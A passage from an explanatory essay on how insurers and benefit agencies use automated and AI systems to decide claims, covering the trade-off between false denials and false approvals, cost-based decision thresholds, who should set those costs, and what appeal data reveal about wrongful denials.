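# Who sets the error trade-off when AI decides insurance claims, benefits and appeals

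## How automated systems decide claims and benefits, and the two ways they go wrong

Insurers and public benefit agencies decide many millions of requests for money, care or support each year, and many now use software for part of that work. Some of this software only checks that forms are complete, while some approves claims that no employee looks at. The insurer or agency that uses the software is the *deployer*, a company that builds or runs it for the deployer is a *vendor*, and the person the request is for is the *claimant*, even when a doctor files it for them.

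Any such system can make two kinds of error. A *false denial* refuses, stops or reclaims something the claimant was entitled to under the rules. A *false approval* grants something the claimant was not entitled to.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from American health insurance, especially from *prior authorization*, the insurer's agreement to pay that a doctor must get before treating the patient. Claims for care already given go through a similar process, but any dispute is then over the bill. Published statistics often cover only one of the two. For example, the federal data behind KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* leave out prior authorization.

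### The path of a claim

When a doctor recommends a spinal injection for back pain, clinic staff find out whether the patient's insurer requires prior authorization, gather the records and submit the request. Software can already do parts of this work. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that pull facts from the patient's electronic record, write the explanation of medical necessity and check the submission for gaps. Insurers, in turn, use models to extract the same facts. The two sides' systems are often poorly connected. Insurers must open electronic channels for these requests by January 1, 2027, but *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reported in November that most were struggling to connect their systems.

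The next step is screening. Software can check whether the plan covers the patient, whether the file is complete and whether anything suggests fraud, then route the request to immediate approval or to a queue for a person. At the decision stage, a system compares the file with the insurer's coverage criteria. One insurer told state regulators that its model could approve a request or pass it to ordinary human review, but could not deny it. Other insurers use software to summarize the clinical notes for a clinician, who then decides.

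The insurer then sends a notice, which software may also draft. After a denial, the patient or doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider, which is called an internal appeal. Mello and colleagues describe tools that write the appeal letter and predict which denials an insurer is likely to reverse.

The next step is outside review by someone independent of the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, a denial that the plan upholds goes to outside review automatically. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that Medicaid managed care, which serves people with low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace plans have no such automatic medical review. Software can help assemble the file at this stage too. If an earlier tool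 left something out of its summary, it may still be missing when the file reaches the outside reviewer.

### Four kinds of system

*Fixed rules* are conditions that a person wrote in advance, such as "approve a repeat injection only if 90 days have passed since the last one". The same facts always give the same answer, so a wrong answer means that the rule or the data is wrong.

*Predictive scores* come from models fitted to past claims. The model estimates how likely a claim is to be valid, or to be fraudulent, and the deployer picks a *decision threshold*, the estimated probability of validity above which the system approves the claim. Mello and colleagues warn that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions treats old denials as correct, including the ones that were mistakes.

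*Care forecasts* estimate how much care a person will need, such as 17 days in a nursing facility. A forecast becomes a decision if the insurer stops paying on day 17. Even a very good forecast leads to errors when used this way. If 17 days is the true median for similar patients, up to half of them need longer, and a hard cutoff would wrongly end payment for everyone who does.

*Language models* read the free text of a file and draft a recommendation, a summary or a letter. They can handle evidence that no rule covers, but their drafts can also include details that are not in the file. They often have no explicit threshold to inspect. How readily a model recommends denial depends on its training and instructions.

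Commercial products mix these approaches, but the distinction matters when reading surveys. The main survey of American health insurers excluded deterministic scorecards and point tables from its definition of AI, so an insurer that denies claims only by fixed rules would count as a non-user.

### Counting the two errors

The table shows a system that denies 12% of 1,000 invented claims. That rate is based on KFF's finding that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard prior authorization requests in 2025. The rate was 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in ACA marketplace plans. The split between valid and invalid claims is also invented, because it can't be worked out from published denial rates.

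| | Approved | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 855 | 45 (false denials) | 900 |
| Invalid claims | 25 (false approvals) | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Two quite different error measures come out of the "denied" column:

- The *false-denial rate* is the share of valid claims that the system denies: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- The *wrong share of denials* is the share of denials that should have been approvals: 45 / 120 = 37.5%.

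Both figures are correct. The system denies 5% of valid claims, and 37.5% of its denials are wrong, so a deployer could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. But a reader who takes 37.5% to be the chance that a valid claim is denied overestimates that chance by a factor of more than seven.

The wrong share can also change even when the system treats valid claims the same way. If only 500 of the 1,000 claims are valid, the same system still denies 5% of valid claims (25) and 75% of invalid ones (375), but the wrong share is now 25 / 400, or about 6%. The wrong share is therefore a bad way to compare insurers whose claimants differ, although it is the natural figure for deciding how many denials to review. The overturn rate on appeal cannot replace either the wrong share or the share of valid claims denied. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior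 Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives an overturn rate of 80.7%, but only for the small, self-selected group of denials that were appealed.

### Why fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other

Suppose the system in the table is a predictive score with its threshold at 60%. The deployer can move the threshold without changing anything else about the model. With the same 1,000 claims, the results might look like this:

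| Decision threshold | False denials | False approvals | All errors | False-denial rate | Wrong share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | 50 | 65 | 1.7% | 23% |
| 60% | 45 | 25 | 70 | 5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 110 | 10 | 120 | 12.2% | 55% |

The model ranks the claims, and the threshold sets how far down the ranking approvals go without changing the order. Somewhere in the middle of the ranking, valid and invalid claims look alike on the evidence in the file, so raising the threshold denies more of both, and lowering it does the opposite.

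Overall accuracy doesn't help much in choosing a threshold. The system is right 93.5% of the time at 40% and 93% of the time at 60%, a difference few buyers would notice in a sales presentation. But the 60% threshold wrongly denies three times as many people. The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and who suffers it.

Better evidence can at least partly resolve this trade-off by reducing both kinds of error. Suppose the deployer approves every claim above 90%, denies every claim below 40%, and asks for the missing records on the 135 claims in between, 95 of which are valid. If the records settle most of these cases, the deployer might wrongly deny only 10 of the 95 valid claims and wrongly approve only 5 of the other 40. Over all 1,000 claims, that makes 25 false denials and 15 false approvals, compared with 45 and 25 at the single 60% threshold. This is plausible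 in practice, since KFF lists missing documentation as one possible reason why insurers reverse so many denials on appeal.

### Delay as a third outcome

But 95 people with valid claims now have to wait and send more records, and some will not manage it. If 19 of them give up and the deployer wrongly denies 8 of the remaining 76, 42 valid claims go unpaid in total, almost as many as the 45 before anyone asked for records. The deployer would count only 23 false denials, because nobody formally refused the other 19 claims.

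Since January 2026, private vendors in Medicare's WISeR pilot (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model) have used AI to process prior authorization for 13 services in six states. The pilot applies to traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer, Bill Curry, who spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection after learning mid-trip that he needed approval. He didn't go back when his clinic wanted him to come a third time to fill out a form.

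The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the pilot, tells vendors to answer within 72 hours. Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit show vendors missed that deadline for a significant number of requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days. In April 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* gave figures from Washington state hospitals: answers took 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's medical system, and procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and the hospitals have their own reasons to dislike it, so these numbers are probably not typical. Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, says most of the requests it approves get a same-day response, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six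 States*.

One of Cantwell's cases shows how the two-by-two table can hide the harm caused by delay. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman, was denied a spinal injection on March 4 and approved for it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application. In between, he could not drive or leave the house. In a table of final outcomes, his claim would count as a success in the "valid, approved" cell.

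Median response times also hide such cases, because they don't show how long the slowest tenth of requests took. Across the insurers that KFF studied, the median response to a standard request in 2025 took about one day, well within the legal limit of 14 or 15 days. Yet in a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed care or medication in the previous two years. The limits for most public-sector health plans have since tightened to seven days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, the health magazine POZ reported. An accurate count of errors would separately list requests still open after the deadline and requests that claimants abandoned.

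### Who can move the trade-off

The deployer has the most direct control because it chooses the threshold, the rules and when a file goes to a person. The vendor can also shift the balance through default settings, training data or the state of its product. About a month before WISeR began, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. The launch date prompted this policy, which eliminates false denials but lets every invalid claim through. Virtix, another vendor in the same pilot, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Cohere Health approved 62% on first submission and 84% after physician review. Patients and paperwork differ between states, so the vendors' strictness may explain only part of this gap.

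The payer is the insurer itself, an employer or taxpayers, depending on whose money is at stake. It shifts the trade-off through contracts. In WISeR, for example, vendors earn a share of what CMS calls "averted expenditures", as Undark (2026) noted. Regulators rarely set a threshold, but they set deadlines and can require a clinician to review denials, which makes denying more expensive. Nearly 30 states have adopted a model bulletin on how insurance law applies to AI, according to NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. In WISeR, CMS is the deployer, the payer and the overseer.

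Human reviewers can correct individual files, but only the ones sent to them. Where software approves the easy cases and sends them the rest, reviewers can catch false denials but never see the false approvals. Claimants have the least power. They can send evidence and appeal, which may change their own result, but they cannot change the threshold, and a language model working on their file takes its instructions from the vendor and the deployer.

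### How widely insurers and agencies use AI

The best figures on insurers' use of AI come from NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, for which 16 states collected answers from 93 health insurers between October 2024 and January 2025. Of these insurers, 84% used AI somewhere in their operations. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) puts the share at 92% when it includes insurers planning or exploring AI use, compared with 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers in earlier surveys, although the car and home surveys defined AI more narrowly.

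Fewer companies use AI in actual decisions. Among the 76 companies selling individual health plans, 68% said they used, planned to use or were exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, but only 29 companies (38%) had it in production. Nine companies (12%) said the same about AI for denials, and four of those had it in production. The count of 29 is uncertain, because in response to a different question in the same survey, only 18 companies reported having AI in production for prior authorization of any kind. When NAIC asked how much of their AI ran with no human intervention, 54 of 84 companies answered none. Of the 78 companies using AI, 65 relied on outside firms for at least part of it.

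These are insurers' own accounts from almost two years ago, and use has very likely grown since. The industry wants at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals to come in real time by 2027, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *How payers are ’embracing AI’s benefits’*, and that is hard to imagine without more automation. However, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) found that some insurers had declined to sign an update to the wider reform pledge. In home and car insurance, Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) reports that AI now commonly estimates damage and sorts incoming claims.

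There seems to be no comparable survey of public agencies, only examples. OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes agencies in Catalonia, Germany and Finland that use AI to support eligibility checks and process documents. In the United States, the Social Security Administration uses AI in deciding disability claims, the subject of a first report announced in the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*. Nobody appears to have counted how many agencies let software stop or refuse a payment, or how often it does so wrongly.

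## Choosing the threshold: what each error costs, and to whom

A deployer that can put a cost on each kind of error can calculate its decision threshold. Take a claim that is valid with probability p. If the system approves it, there is a 1 − p chance that the approval is a mistake, so the expected cost of approving is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false approval. If the system denies it, there is a p chance that the denial is a mistake, so the expected cost of denying is p × C_FD, where C_FD is the cost of a false denial. Approving is cheaper on average when

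(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_FD

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_FD), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FD)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version for machine learning, in which correct decisions can have costs too.

Suppose a wrongly approved spinal injection costs $2,000, and a wrongly denied one costs the patient $8,000 in pain, lost work and later treatment. The threshold is 2,000 / (2,000 + 8,000) = 0.2, so the system should approve any request with more than a 20% chance of being valid. If the deployer values a false denial at only $500, the threshold rises to 2,000 / (2,000 + 500) = 0.8. The same model would then deny a request with a 50% chance of being valid, which it would have approved under the first valuation.

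The two valuations also rank the three thresholds for the 1,000 invented claims differently:

| Decision threshold | False denials | False approvals | Total cost if a false denial costs $8,000 | Total cost if a false denial costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | 50 | $220,000 | $107,500 |
| 60% | 45 | 25 | $410,000 | $72,500 |
| 90% | 110 | 10 | $900,000 | $75,000 |

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the relative weight of the two errors from the threshold. A deployer with a 60% threshold acts as if a false approval were 1.5 times as bad as a false denial, and at 90%, as if it were nine times as bad, whether or not anyone there has discussed it. Classification software often defaults to 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this default a convention with no clear principle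 behind it, and notes that panels writing clinical guidelines generally choose other values.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a committee can agree that a false denial is, say, four times as bad as a false approval without estimating either in dollars. If it can't agree on a ratio, it can try several and see how much the results change. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which applies the same rule to allocating donated kidneys, reports results for seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9.

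### Whose losses count

If an insurer counts only its own cash, its cheapest policy can be to deny every request. Approving a $2,000 request costs it $2,000 whether or not the request is valid. Denying the request costs nothing if it is invalid and perhaps $200 in complaint handling if it is valid. Elkan excludes such numbers as unreasonable, because a mistake should cost more than the correct decision. For an insurer, that is true only if it counts the harm to patients, or if appeals, regulators and lost customers make wrongful denials expensive enough. Contracts that reward denial make that less likely.

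The cost of a false approval also depends on whose losses are counted. A wrongly paid $2,000 cash benefit costs the agency $2,000, but society loses less because the recipient has the money. Society's loss is mainly the cost of raising the tax, plus the effect of any further invalid claims the payment encourages. An unnecessary operation can do more harm than the loss of the money spent on it, because the patient also runs the risks of surgery.

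It is easy to count the same money twice. A deployer might enter $2,000 as the cost of each false approval and also credit itself with $2,000 "saved" for each correct denial. The difference between the two outcomes is then $4,000, although only $2,000 was at stake, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Elkan found a similar error in a well-known dataset on bank loans and recommends measuring every outcome from the decision-maker's position before the decision.

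### What the rule needs from the model and the file

The formula assumes *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the claims that score 0.7 are valid. A model can rank claims well without being calibrated. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1 even when the ranking is right. He suggests finding the working threshold from data. With a target of 0.2, the deployer would check a sample of carefully decided claims and look for the score at which one claim in five is valid.

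Calibration can also fail when a vendor moves a model to a new population. Suppose a vendor fitted its model to claims of which 90% were valid, but only half of a new client's claims are valid. By Elkan's correction formula, a score of 80% then corresponds to a true probability of about 31%, provided that valid claims and invalid claims each look the same as before. If the approval threshold is between 31% and 80%, approving a claim with that score would have been correct for the original population but would be a mistake for the new one.

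Language models may also not act on the probabilities they give. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on cases from 20 datasets in fields such as finance and medicine. Each model was asked for a probability, then given the same evidence with the costs of each error and asked for a decision. The models often chose actions that contradicted their stated probabilities, and those probabilities shifted when the costs were included. Training on the decision rule helped substantially. The largest commercial models are more consistent, according to earlier work the paper cites, but many deployers prefer small models that keep claimants' data on their own machines. For these deployers, writing the costs into a prompt may not produce the threshold they intended.

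Costs also differ between claimants. For a patient who can work through the pain, a wrongful denial of the $2,000 injection might cost $3,000, which gives a threshold of 0.4. For a patient who can't leave the house, it might cost $18,000, which gives 0.1. A single threshold set between these is too lenient for the first patient and too strict for the second. But with separate thresholds, two people with equally strong evidence can get different answers, which may be hard for a deployer to defend if the coverage rules don't mention hardship. Price creates a similar problem. If a drug costs $200,000 and wrongly denying it costs $8,000, the threshold is 0.96, although coverage rules don't usually require stronger evidence for more expensive treatments. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) adds that a decision-maker may reasonably be averse to risk or give extra weight to people who are worse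 off, neither of which is reflected in a simple comparison of average costs.

The last requirement is a policy for missing evidence. The two error costs also determine when to ask for more records. Suppose asking costs $600 per claim in staff time and delay, and the records always show whether the claim is valid. If a wrongful approval costs $2,000 and a wrongful denial costs $8,000, the cheapest policy is to approve claims that are more than 70% likely to be valid, deny those less than 7.5% likely, and request records for the rest. If asking cost more than $1,600, it would never be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out claimants who never reply, and the deployer has to decide what happens to them.

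### Burdens of proof and defaults

Many deployers never write down a probability threshold, but their procedures imply one. American civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which amounts to a threshold of 50% and treats the two errors as equally bad. If an agency instead had to be 75% sure that a benefit was invalid before stopping it, it would keep paying whenever the chance that the benefit was valid was above 25%. That rule treats a false denial as three times as bad as a false approval. Legal standards of proof rarely come with numbers, so these conversions are rough, but they let people compare a legal standard with a software setting.

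Defaults for incomplete files can matter more than the official standard. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) describes prior authorization for prescription drugs, under which a patient whose doctor does not complete the form must pay the full price. For those patients the threshold is effectively 100%, however strong their medical case. If 70% of them would have qualified, the default makes sense only if a false denial is less than 43% as bad as a false approval, or if the form is a very valuable source of information. An agency that keeps paying while it waits for records has chosen the opposite default, which favors the claimant.

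A bright-line rule can have the same effect for a whole class of claims. In 2013 Medicare barred its audit contractors from reviewing hospital stays that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. For audit purposes, longer stays no longer had to meet any threshold, whatever was wrong with the patient. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023) uses the rule as a natural experiment, because patients who arrived just after midnight were less likely to reach a second midnight than those who arrived just before, and so were more exposed to audits.

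### Is the threshold a value judgement?

A claimant's file doesn't show how bad a mistake would be. Yamin and colleagues included this problem in their tests by sometimes withholding the cost of an error. In those cases, the correct response was to give a probability, point out that the cost was missing and decline to decide, because the threshold can't be set without that cost.

Rudner (1953) made a philosophical version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he argued, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The same reasoning applies to the hypothesis that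 a claim is valid.

The best-known reply came from Richard Jeffrey in 1956. As Karaca (2021) recounts in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Jeffrey held that scientists should only supply probabilities and leave the decision to whoever must act. A doctor about to vaccinate a child against polio and a veterinarian about to vaccinate a monkey can use the same probability that the vaccine is safe but weigh the risks differently. Rudner had already considered this objection and answered that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, so scientists must still make the same judgement about the probability itself. This seems a bit hasty, since one can report 0.7 as a best estimate without treating it as settled.

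Douglas (2000) gives a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, she argues that researchers risk error well before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify ambiguous data and interpret results. Someone who sees only the final number can't correct for those choices. In claims work, a vendor makes a similar choice when it decides how to label old denials that nobody appealed. If it labels them all correct, its model will lean toward denial, and the deployer can't see this from the scores.

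Karaca extends the argument to how heavily developers weight each type of error when training a classifier. He argues that the data can't determine these weights, so developers have to make a social judgement. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, partly disagrees. He thinks some arguments of this type conclude too quickly that values must settle whatever the data don't, because many design choices can be justified by the aim of learning accurately. But he agrees that putting those justifications into practice brings in other values.

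This dispute matters less for the threshold itself than it might seem. Jeffrey agreed that whoever acts on a probability has to weigh the outcomes, so on his view too, choosing between 0.2 and 0.8 is a value judgement. He and Douglas differ over whether a vendor can supply a neutral score for the deployer to apply its values to. In practice, a vendor can easily build values into the score. Elkan shows that if a developer discards three-quarters of the invalid claims from the training data, a 50% threshold on the resulting model behaves like a 20% threshold on the original data. A buyer who sees "50%" in the settings would conclude that the two errors count equally, when a false denial is actually weighted four times as heavily as a false approval. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and weighting the errors openly afterwards, which also lets people debate the value judgement.

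Experts can still inform the choice of how much weight to give each error, because how many people give up after a denial and what happens to their health are questions of fact.

### What stricter screening saves and costs

The best evidence on prior authorization comes from Medicare's drug program, which assigns many low-income members to a plan at random. Plans differ in which drugs need authorization, so Brot and colleagues could compare people whose plan required it for a drug with people whose plan covered the same drug without it, from 2007 to 2015. Requiring authorization cut the number of people using the drug by 26.9%. About half of those who went without it switched to a related drug, and the rest took nothing in its place.

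Together, all the restrictions saved about $96 in drug spending per person per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. To estimate the paperwork cost, Brot and colleagues assume that insurers rejected about 4% of requests. If that is roughly right, most of the drop in use came from doctors who prescribed something else or never applied, which a count of formal denials would have missed.

Whether the savings were worthwhile depends on what the drugs patients went without were worth to them, and estimates of that vary widely. If the restrictions screened out the patients who valued the drugs least, the loss was about $56 per person per year, less than the $86 in net savings. If they screened out patients at random, it was about $207. Brot and colleagues inferred these values from how people respond to drug prices, which may be a poor guide to medical benefit. Their direct test of health effects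 was inconclusive, because the estimates are compatible with either a 14% increase or a 20% decrease in deaths among people whose drugs all became restricted.

Shi's study of Medicare audits is more favorable to strict screening. Private firms reviewed hospital stays, reclaimed money for unnecessary ones, and were paid a share of the payments they corrected. Shi compared neighboring hospitals under more and less aggressive auditors and found that each dollar spent on audits saved Medicare $24–29. About 90% of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients. For every $1,000 saved, hospitals spent $178–218 on compliance, mostly on one-time costs that included software to check whether an admission was necessary.

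Shi used the two-midnights rule to look for harm. Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, with reductions of up to 25% for those of medium severity, but these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This is decent evidence that the audits mostly deterred admissions of little value. It doesn't rule out harm that never leads to a return visit, such as weeks of avoidable pain.

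Some evidence points the other way. In *Health Care Rationing in Public Insurance Programs*, Layton, Maestas and colleagues (2022) studied Texas's Medicaid program when it relaxed a strict limit on prescriptions and moved people into private managed care. People got more high-value drugs and outpatient care and had fewer avoidable hospitalizations, but the program's costs rose significantly. Because the two changes happened together, the results are only a rough indication of the effect of the limit alone.

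Doctors report much more harm. In an American Medical Association survey cited in The American Spectator's *Medicare for All, Surgery for Some*, 30% said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event. But the association campaigns against prior authorization, and the share of doctors who remember such an event doesn't measure how often a denial causes one.

None of these studies measures C_FD directly, because none separates valid requests from invalid ones. They also mostly concern paperwork that doctors and hospitals handle. Brot and colleagues note that research on hurdles claimants must clear themselves has tended to find the opposite pattern, in which the hurdles screen out people who would have benefited a lot. The Medicare results are therefore weak evidence for stricter checks on welfare applicants.

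### Who should set the costs

The deployer has the best information. It knows what claims cost, how many people appeal and how much staff time a review takes, and it can set a different threshold for each service and revise it within weeks. Brot and colleagues simulated extending prior authorization to every unrestricted drug and found that the extra paperwork would cost more than it saved, which suggests that insurers had already picked the drugs where screening saves money. But that comparison leaves out most of the harm to patients. Garden-Monheit and Freer, in *Ban Prior Authorization*, a report for the American Economic Liberties Project, argue that a company that profits from denying care has a conflict of interest that should disqualify it from deciding what is medically necessary. That argument applies less to a public agency, which makes no profit, though an agency under pressure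 to cut spending or fraud has a similar reason to undercount false denials.

A legislature can weigh claimants against the people who pay premiums and taxes, and voters can vote its members out if they dislike the result. It can also bind all insurers at once, so a lenient company doesn't attract the most expensive patients and lose money. Legislatures already make this choice when they assign a burden of proof, and American courts weigh related interests when they decide how much procedure the Constitution requires before an agency cuts off a benefit. A legislature could fix how much worse one error is than the other, for example by declaring that a false denial of disability benefits is four times as bad as a false approval. It would leave deployers to apply that ratio, because it couldn't sensibly set thresholds for thousands of services itself. The main weakness is that claimants are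 usually a minority of voters.

The cost of a false denial differs greatly between claimants. Clinicians and caseworkers who see a claimant may know facts that no statute or model setting contains, such as that the person can't leave the house. Jeffrey's example of the doctor and the veterinarian supports this kind of local judgement. The American Economic Liberties Project's August 2026 press release, *New Economic Liberties Report Calls for Federal and State Bans*, goes further and would leave decisions about medical necessity to the treating physician.

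However, physicians have interests of their own. A federal advisory commission that Shi cites argued in 2015 that hospitals were admitting Medicare patients for short stays because those stays were very profitable. Physicians can also give up too quickly on getting a patient's treatment approved. Brot and colleagues estimate that a prior authorization form, which costs a practice about $19 to complete, reduces use of a drug as much as charging patients $441 per prescription would. Either doctors mostly drop prescriptions that matter little, or they give too little weight to their patients' interests compared with the paperwork. Caseworkers have a different problem, because they usually work for the agency whose money is at stake.

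Claimants know most directly how much harm a false denial does, and they are the people harmed. False approvals can also hurt them, at least where a fixed budget means that paying invalid claims leaves less for valid ones. Because other people pay most of the bill, claimants might set the threshold too low, which is a reason not to let them decide alone. It is a much weaker reason to exclude them from the decision, and the evidence suggests that other people are not good at guessing what claimants want.

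### How claimants and non-claimants trade speed against errors

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, chose between a public servant who takes eight weeks and an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejects 5% to 30% more people. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

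On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI in all 36 combinations, by 5.9 points on average. Some participants had to predict the other group's answers. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

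The British experiment involved 1,462 people, about half of them claiming Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The average participant accepted five percentage points more false rejections per week saved, and claimants were again less willing, by 5.7 points. This time Dong and colleagues paid people a small bonus for accurate guesses about the other group. Claimants' guesses were off by less than a point, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Having claimed other benefits in the past, knowing current claimants, or being told that anyone wrongly rejected could ask for redress made no detectable difference. The redress result weakens the argument of deployers who defend a high error rate by pointing to the right of appeal.

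The third experiment suggests that claimants worry no more about wrongful rejection than non-claimants do. In it, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs, so a general dislike of AI could not affect their answers. Claimants gave false rejections about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and speed about 51% less. Both groups cared far more about accuracy than about speed. A welfare agency that justifies a less accurate system by its faster decisions may therefore overestimate how much claimants value speed.

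These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, and all of the answers are hypothetical. The first two experiments took place in February and September 2022, according to the 2024 preprint *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so attitudes to AI may have changed a good deal since then. The surveys also asked people to trade false rejections against waiting time and never mentioned false approvals, so the answers can't be used directly in the formula. To get a cost ratio from claimants, an agency would have to ask them something like how many invalid claims it should be willing to pay to avoid wrongly refusing one valid claim. An answer of four would put the threshold at 0.2.

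## Measuring wrongful denials and wrongful approvals

After choosing a threshold, a deployer still has to measure how many wrongful denials and wrongful approvals result. Denials are easy to count, but identifying the wrongful ones requires reviewing the cases again. This mostly happens only when a claimant appeals, so public debate about wrongful denials relies heavily on appeal data.

### What appeal data can show

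The most complete figures cover Medicare Advantage. In 2024, according to KFF, insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization determinations and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

The 80.7% is often quoted as if it were the share of all denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that insurers reversed is much smaller: 11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%, or about 380,000 denials. Insurers upheld another 2.2%, and nobody tested the remaining 88.5%. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, the wrong share of denials was at least 9.3%. It could have been as high as 97.8%, if all the unappealed denials were wrong too. The answer depends almost entirely on what one assumes about them:

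| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong share of all denials |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 8% (a tenth of the overturn rate) | 16% |
| 40% (half the overturn rate) | 45% |
| 81% (the same as the overturn rate) | 81% |
| All | 98% |

The figure in the fourth row is probably too high, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to argue it. The figure in the first row is probably too low, because many people with strong cases don't appeal, either because they are too ill or because they don't know that they can. Appeal data can't narrow the range further.

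Which type of denial looks worse can depend on who appeals. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance rides and won 26.3%. Equipment denials had the higher overturn rate, but appeals reversed only 1% of all equipment denials, compared with about 5% of all ambulance denials. Neither measure shows which type of denial was wrong more often.

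The same numbers give a range for the false-denial rate, the share of valid requests that insurers deny. If all 48.7 million approvals in Medicare Advantage were correct, the rate was between 0.8% and 7.6%. If some approvals were mistakes, there were fewer valid requests, and both ends of the range are higher.

### Why the 9% is not a firm floor

Some reversals don't correct a mistake by the insurer. An appeal often brings new documents. If a clinic forgot to attach a scan, the insurer may have been right to deny the request without it and to approve the request once the scan arrived. The patient was entitled to the treatment all along, so this is still a false denial in the sense used here, but a better model would not have prevented it. In other cases the patient's condition gets worse between the two decisions, so the first denial may not have been an error.

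Partial decisions make the count even less clear. KFF gives the example of an insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions, which counts as a denial. If the insurer approves two more on appeal, that counts as a reversal, even though it still refuses the other two.

Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to reverse denials they consider correct. A plan that upholds a denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that losing that review hurts the plan's star rating, its public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to concede most of them. Some of the 380,000 reversals may therefore reflect a wish to avoid independent review more than a belief that the denial was wrong.

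*OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argues in its own defense that published overturn rates mix paperwork problems, such as missing documents, with clinical disagreements. The article also quotes Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, who sensibly proposes requiring insurers to explain each reversal. A deployer could start doing this immediately with a short list of codes: the reviewer judged the same file differently, the claimant sent records that already existed, the claimant's condition changed, or the insurer conceded without deciding. The first code would count the errors that better software or reviewers could have avoided.

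The upper end of the range isn't firm either, since insurers can wrongly uphold a denial.

### Comparing markets and years

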